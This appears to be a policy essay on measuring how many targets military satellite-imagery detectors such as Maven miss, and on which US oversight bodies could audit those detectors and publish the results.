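In a second arm of the experiment, people reviewed images with at least one detection scoring below 0.5. They discarded wrong boxes and confirmed or adjusted the others. After ten rounds, recall was 87 percent and missed trees had fallen by 48 percent. An agency might therefore raise recall by having analysts review low-scoring detections and using the results for training, even if it keeps a higher threshold for daily work. This review would still leave out images in which the detector proposed nothing.

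Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors by having people accept or reject proposed boxes instead of drawing them, but they started with labels stating which objects each photograph contained. If a person rejected a box in a photograph known to contain a dog, the software ruled out that location and proposed another in the next round. The labels therefore kept a missed dog on record until someone confirmed a box around it. The resulting detector reached 45 percent mAP with 5.8 hours of human work. Training on hand-drawn boxes reached 51 percent but would have taken an estimated 33 to 53 hours. These results do not show that accepting and rejecting would be enough without the labels.

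They needed only one box per object type in each photograph, so a second dog could stay unlabelled. They took background examples from regions that overlapped a confirmed box by less than half, so training could still treat that second dog as background. An imagery agency usually has no list of which tiles contain vehicles, but it could use the same method when it does have one, for example from a reliable report that a unit is at a certain base.

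A random audit can break the loop because people search every sampled tile, whether or not the detector flagged anything in it. They label the vehicles it missed, and the rest of a fully searched tile can be trusted as background. But a sample of 3,000 tiles may contain only three misses, so the agency will also need to use a targeted search to find vehicles similar to the missed ones.

Once a detector has some examples, reviewing its flags can supply more. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) started with 203 known sites of bio-digesters, which produce gas from organic waste. Reviewers checked the highest-ranked detections, added 149 unlabelled sites, retrained the detector and found another 205. Software that looks for missing labels directly is less dependable. Penquitt and colleagues found that such methods performed poorly on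 real labelling errors, although they had done well on artificial ones in earlier work.

The agency should keep some of the audited tiles out of training. If it trains the detector on all of them, the next version may recognise those particular vehicles, and a test on the same tiles would overstate its recall.

### Routine checks and new measurements

Even a good estimate of recall goes out of date, so the agency should keep sampling. It could draw a random sample every month, as the benefit auditors do. One person would need about seven hours to search a thousand unflagged tiles, which would contain about one target at an elusion rate of 0.1 percent.

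One month's sample is too small to act on, but a quarter's may be large enough. If the elusion rate stayed at 0.1 percent, 3,000 tiles would contain eight or more targets only about 1 percent of the time. If the rate tripled, that would happen about two thirds of the time. In the example with 8,000 confirmed tiles, if the rate tripled while the number of vehicles present stayed the same, recall would have dropped from 89 to 67 percent. The rate could also rise because more vehicles had arrived, so the agency would need to recalculate recall before concluding that the detector had become less accurate.

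That is too slow to catch a sudden failure, and users will not always notice one. Probasco reports that soldiers using the Maven Smart System saw an algorithm's performance decline as the weather shifted and worked with developers to improve it. She doesn't specify whether they saw more false alarms, which are easy to notice, or more misses.

The agency should therefore also measure recall again whenever one of these things changes:

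| Change | Why recall may differ |
|---|---|
| Season | Snow changes the background, and leaves hide vehicles or fall and expose them |
| Region | The terrain and types of vehicle differ from those in the training images |
| Sensor | The resolution, viewing angle or kind of image is new |
| Model version or threshold | Retraining can lower the scores of real objects, and a new threshold changes which ones analysts see |

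Models can change faster than analysts can audit them. Whitworth said that one NGA system lets troops in the field train a new model in hours or days instead of months, while a human search of 3,000 tiles takes about 22 hours. Before releasing a new version, the agency can run it over a fixed set of tiles that analysts have already audited, and hold it back if it finds fewer of the known vehicles than the previous version did. This needs no new human search, but it can't show how well the model performs on fresh snow or an unfamiliar launcher, so analysts should audit a new random sample as soon as the model is in use. Until they have that result, they should treat the new version's recall in that area as unknown and not use the old figure to interpret an empty result.

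## What an independent audit in the United States would require

An agency can run every check described so far on its own detector, but outsiders then have to trust the result. Several US bodies could audit the detector independently or verify the agency's own audit. None has publicly reported how many objects Maven's detectors miss, and the body with the most suitable legal powers lost most of its civilian staff in 2025.

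### What the NGA's accreditation covers

In August 2024 the NGA began a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. In its announcement, the NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. The announcement does not mention a minimum recall or any check on a model once it is in use.

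Reviewing test procedures is worthwhile because a competent reviewer would object to flaws such as scoring recall only against objects that the detector itself had found. But a detector can do poorly on a sound test. A developer could test a detector on carefully labelled images, honestly report recall of 60 percent, and still meet a standard that covers only procedures.

Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) quotes Whitworth as saying that the agency's accreditation scheme addresses "just the quality of the model", which could include recall. In May 2025 Whitworth said that the NGA had set criteria for its model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and how its developers trained and tested it. By then the agency had accredited two models, one used by its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency. Model cards often give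 recall on a test set, so recall figures for these two models may exist. Those figures would apply to the developer's test images, which may differ a lot from the imagery that analysts now rely on the detector to search.

The NGA's page on AI also lists, among Maven's achievements, improving models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It isn't clear whether the models have reached that level or whether it is still a goal. If the statement is based on a measurement, somebody has compared the models with people on the same images, and an auditor should ask for that comparison first.

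In spring 2026 the NGA opened accreditation more widely. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported a campaign running until 21 July, and SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* described it as a 90-day process in which companies could have their algorithms validated. Accreditation could help companies win contracts, because buyers would consider their models vetted for operational use. Neither report mentions testing after a model enters service. The NGA was also finalising a broader AI framework in May, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026), and that framework could require such testing.

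On the public evidence, accreditation examines the methods used to develop and test a model. It may or may not involve measured recall, and it has no stated role after the model is fielded. When the NGA accredits a model for its own programme, the accreditation also isn't independent, because the people who accredit the model and the people who use it work for the same director.

AGAIM could still be a useful place to add a check on misses. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that the agency would expect to see accredited models on geospatial intelligence systems. If programmes had to sample their unflagged imagery to keep their models accredited, the requirement would cover most of the important detectors.

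### The Pentagon's operational testers

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, already does the work closest to such an audit. Congress created it in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in combat. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress and has a legal right to the Defense Department records its work requires. According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024, the office oversaw 265 systems, approved 65 test plans and published 47 reports that year.

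In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Members of the armed services committees set out the effects in an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. Civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. That is nearly six programmes per civilian post, up from about two. (The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives different totals for the programmes, 251 and 152, but a similar fall.)

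Several of the losses would directly affect an imagery audit. The reorganisation ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the test data, and staff had no access to the central data for about two months. They also lost access to some of the secure rooms for handling highly classified material. Some staff told the GAO they had to cover types of weapon they didn't know well. The GAO said the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and Hegseth predicted in his memo that it would save more than $300 million a year.

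Outsiders can't easily tell whether DOT&E oversees Maven. DOT&E's *Publications* page offered a public list of programmes dated 14 May 2026, which is worth checking when planning an audit. The link on DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page, dated 2 July, works only for people with a military access card. Smaller and faster programmes are often left off the list. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in one fast-track buying route. In its cover letter, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that DOT&E oversees such programmes and classified ones.

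DOT&E's stated plans would suit the testing of a detector well. The office wants to use data from real operations as well as formal tests, and to work with companies to build diagnostics into software so that testers can spot faults early. A detector could, for example, store the candidates it discards. DOT&E also advocates rigorous statistical design, which an elusion test needs. But with 30 civilian posts, it would probably have to give up other work to audit Maven properly.

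### Inspectors general, the GAO and the CDAO

The Pentagon's inspector general can audit almost anything in the department. In January 2022 the office published an evaluation of how Project Maven monitored and managed its contracts, not of what the detectors missed. The office's independence is limited because the defence secretary can stop an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary judges this necessary for national security and tells Congress.

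The NGA has its own inspector general, whom the agency's director appoints. The inspector general of the intelligence community covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, so that office could examine the NGA's models, but its authority over a military platform such as the Maven Smart System is less certain. These offices could check whether the NGA follows a sampling procedure, but they would have to borrow analysts to judge the imagery itself.

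The GAO is outside the executive branch, so neither Hegseth nor the NGA can cancel its work. Its published reports cover the Pentagon's AI plans and purchasing rules, and its 2026 audit of DOT&E shows that it can examine an organisation's capacity in detail. The GAO can sue for most federal records, but not for those on activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. An audit of the NGA's detectors would therefore depend on cooperation or strong backing from Congress.

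The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has more technical background. It has funded software for testing computer-vision models, and DOT&E's list of publications includes an AI document that the two offices issued jointly with three others. However, the Pentagon's March 2026 order gave the CDAO oversight of the Maven Smart System, so the office can't independently audit that platform. As a customer for the NGA's detections, it still has good reason to ask how many targets are missing from them.

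### Testing rules and recent law

Existing rules call for realistic tests, but it is unclear whether they apply to a detector that advises analysts. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023, requires realistic operational testing and further tests after a system changes. It covers weapons that cue targets to an operator, but a detector that feeds an intelligence platform is arguably not part of any weapon, even when soldiers use its output to choose targets.

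DoD Manual 5000.101, dated December 2024, deals specifically with operational tests of systems that use AI. It is part of a wider policy from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), under which planning for operational tests starts at the same time as the programme. DOT&E has also said that software and AI are too complex for dedicated operational tests alone, which is a good argument for sampling a detector's output throughout its service. These rules matter most for systems that DOT&E oversees, so their practical effect on Maven depends partly on whether it is on DOT&E's oversight list.

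In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough funding for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including the kind of research-centre contracts that the 2025 memo ended (Section 904). The act also requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models (Section 1533). The framework could require programmes to measure recall on unflagged imagery, but a general standard for testing models can easily omit this measurement, as AGAIM's published description does.

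### What an auditor would need

Most of this list must be in place before the audit begins, because nobody can recover imagery or scores that a system has discarded.

1. The unflagged imagery. Without it, there is nothing to sample. Storage is a minor problem for satellite images. A million tiles 192 metres on a side, at half a metre and two bytes per pixel, take up about 300 gigabytes, roughly a millionth of the 290 petabytes that Whitworth said the NGA keeps with one cloud provider. Drone video is harder. The NGA plans to supply models for use on autonomous systems, and if a drone transmits only what its detector flags, the rest of the video may never reach anyone. Such a drone would need to record random stretches of video for later collection.

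2. The scores of discarded candidates. They let the auditor search more heavily where misses are likely, and they show whether a lower threshold would have recovered a missed vehicle. A contract should oblige the vendor to supply these scores, because the government may otherwise receive only the final boxes.

3. Dated logs of model versions, thresholds and filters. An auditor has to know which detector searched each tile. The logs should also identify imagery that no detector had processed. In 2024 Whitworth said that the growing number of models and detections was slowing the system down, because computing power had not kept up. An image waiting in a queue has no flags on it, but a vehicle in that image is a delay and not a detector's miss.

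4. The right to draw the sample. The auditor should choose tiles at random from the full list, after comparing it with the record of what the satellites collected. A programme office that chose the tiles might leave out cloudy days or a troublesome region without meaning to deceive anyone, and recall would look too high.

5. Cleared readers who work for neither the programme nor the vendor. Vendor staff have a stake in the result. Even honest readers can share a detector's blind spots if they labelled its training images, since they may overlook the same kinds of vehicle that it never learned to find.

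6. Pass marks fixed beforehand. The earlier design for showing 90 percent recall used 19,000 tiles and allowed up to 10 to contain a target. If 14 did, the sample would support only about 87 percent, and it would be tempting to decide afterwards that 87 percent was enough.

7. Results by target class and condition. Suppose a detector finds 810 of 900 vehicles on bare ground and 30 of 100 in snow. Its overall recall is 84 percent, which tells a commander in a snowy region almost nothing useful. Each combination needs a sample of its own, so the auditor should start with those where a miss would do the most harm.

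An audit of the whole system, from image to report, also has to link the analysts' decisions recorded on the CDAO's platform to any discarded scores the NGA holds.

The GAO's work on weapons testing shows why an auditor should be involved early. In December 2025 it found that the Defense Department's policies for its main buying routes largely failed to involve testers early, and it made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with a recommendation to have testers help shape buying strategies, and in March 2026 it was planning to revise its policies, according to the GAO. According to the August letter, the department had not yet addressed any of the 13. For a detector, testers who are involved late could find that the scores have already been deleted.

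### How the existing bodies compare

The table compares what each body could do under its current powers and position. No public source shows that any of them has asked for all seven items.

| Body | Imagery, scores and logs | Right to draw the sample | Cleared, independent readers | Pass marks and detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA accreditation (AGAIM) | Own records available; vendors must supply theirs | Could make it a condition of accreditation | Cleared, but not independent for NGA models | Criteria not public |
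| DOT&E | Legal right to Defense Department records | Yes, through an approved test plan | Independent, but short of staff | Could set both; none public for Maven |
| Pentagon inspector general | Broad access, which the secretary can block | Yes, within an audit | Would have to borrow analysts | Could check against a standard set elsewhere |
| Intelligence community inspector general | Access to intelligence programmes; platform less certain | Yes, for those programmes | Would have to borrow analysts | Could check against a standard set elsewhere |
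| GAO | Broad access, weaker for intelligence | Yes, if the agency cooperates | Would have to borrow analysts | Could report both to Congress |
| CDAO | Platform records; needs the NGA's for the rest | Only with the NGA's agreement | Not independent for the platform | Could set both for the department |

DOT&E is the strongest candidate on paper, but the main thing it lacks is staff. The simplest arrangement would be for the NGA to do the routine sampling and for DOT&E to check it. DOT&E would draw some of the samples itself, have its own readers search them, and plant known targets to find out how many the NGA's readers miss. This would need far fewer outside staff than a complete second audit. If DOT&E could not do this, an inspector general could do much the same with analysts on loan from an agency that doesn't build or run the detectors.

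### Would published miss rates help an enemy hide?

Detailed audit results could help an enemy avoid detection, so the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has good reason to classify them. Even an overall miss rate might help an enemy decide how much effort to spend on camouflage.

But this is an objection to publishing the miss rate, and an agency can measure it privately. The threat of concealment is also a strong reason to measure it. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that clever adversaries would confound the training data and the models, and that he trusted analysts with decades of experience to recognise this very quickly and recalibrate. But in accept-or-reject review, those analysts would never see a vehicle the detector had missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged imagery would let them find some of these vehicles, at least those a person can spot.

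An enemy may learn a good deal about an American detector's weaknesses without any American report, for instance by testing its camouflage against commercial detectors and satellite images. If so, secrecy would leave American commanders knowing less about those weaknesses than the enemy does.

### Staff, speed and commanders' judgement

Cleared analysts are scarce, and Whitworth called labelling images for the models "an additional tax on their time", but an audit would need few of them. An audit of ten combinations of target and condition, with 3,000 unflagged tiles each and two readers per tile, would take about 430 hours at the pace of the workers who counted buildings, or 1,720 hours a year if the agency repeated it every quarter. If vehicles take five times as long to find as buildings, the work would occupy four or five of the agency's nearly 16,000 people full time.

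For very rare targets, the cheaper test would be to plant examples in the imagery. Money seems a smaller obstacle than security clearances. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned a data-labelling contract with a ceiling of more than $700 million, and 1 percent of that would be more than $7 million. The agency should hire a different company for the audit from the one that labels the training images.

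Models change faster than anyone can audit them, so an audit of one version would often be out of date when published. This is a reason to audit the testing routine as well as the model, by checking that every new version goes through the fixed-tile test and the fresh random sample described earlier. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be quick enough not to delay new models, and sampling after release fits that aim quite well.

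A commander is the right person to decide whether a gain in speed is worth a given number of misses, but needs to know that number first. Some officers may feel that commanders can judge a tool's usefulness for themselves, and they have some evidence, since Whitworth said that a team of 20 using Maven had matched the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. But a commander might learn of a missed launcher only when it fires, and people can be satisfied with a search that misses most of what they want. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were satisfied with one that found a fifth of it.

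### A classified report with a public summary

The usual way to reconcile secrecy with oversight is to give Congress the details in a classified report and publish a shorter version. DOT&E does this for missile defence, where an enemy would also benefit from knowing the weak points. It produced a classified annual assessment of the system in fiscal 2024, and its public report for 2025 includes a chapter on missile defence.

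For imagery detectors, the classified report would give recall and its confidence interval for each target, region and sensor. The public summary could say who drew the sample, who examined it, how many tiles they searched, and what share of the detectors in service had been audited. These details would not help an enemy place vehicles where a detector would miss them. It is harder to decide whether to publish that a detector had passed or failed. Waiting about a year would reduce the risk, because the agency would probably have replaced the model by then, although a weakness such as missing objects under netting could persist through several versions.

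Public access to DOT&E's reports is fragile. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July 2026. The Defense Department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". DOT&E must by law give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, and POGO argues that another statute requires the Pentagon to post it online. The files were still at their old addresses in mid-August, and POGO has published an archive of links to them.

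Congress could protect a summary on detectors from removal by having the Government Accountability Office (GAO) verify and publish it. The GAO posts reports on its own website, where the Pentagon can't take them down. It published its audit of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) there in June, a month before DOT&E's own reports became hard to find.
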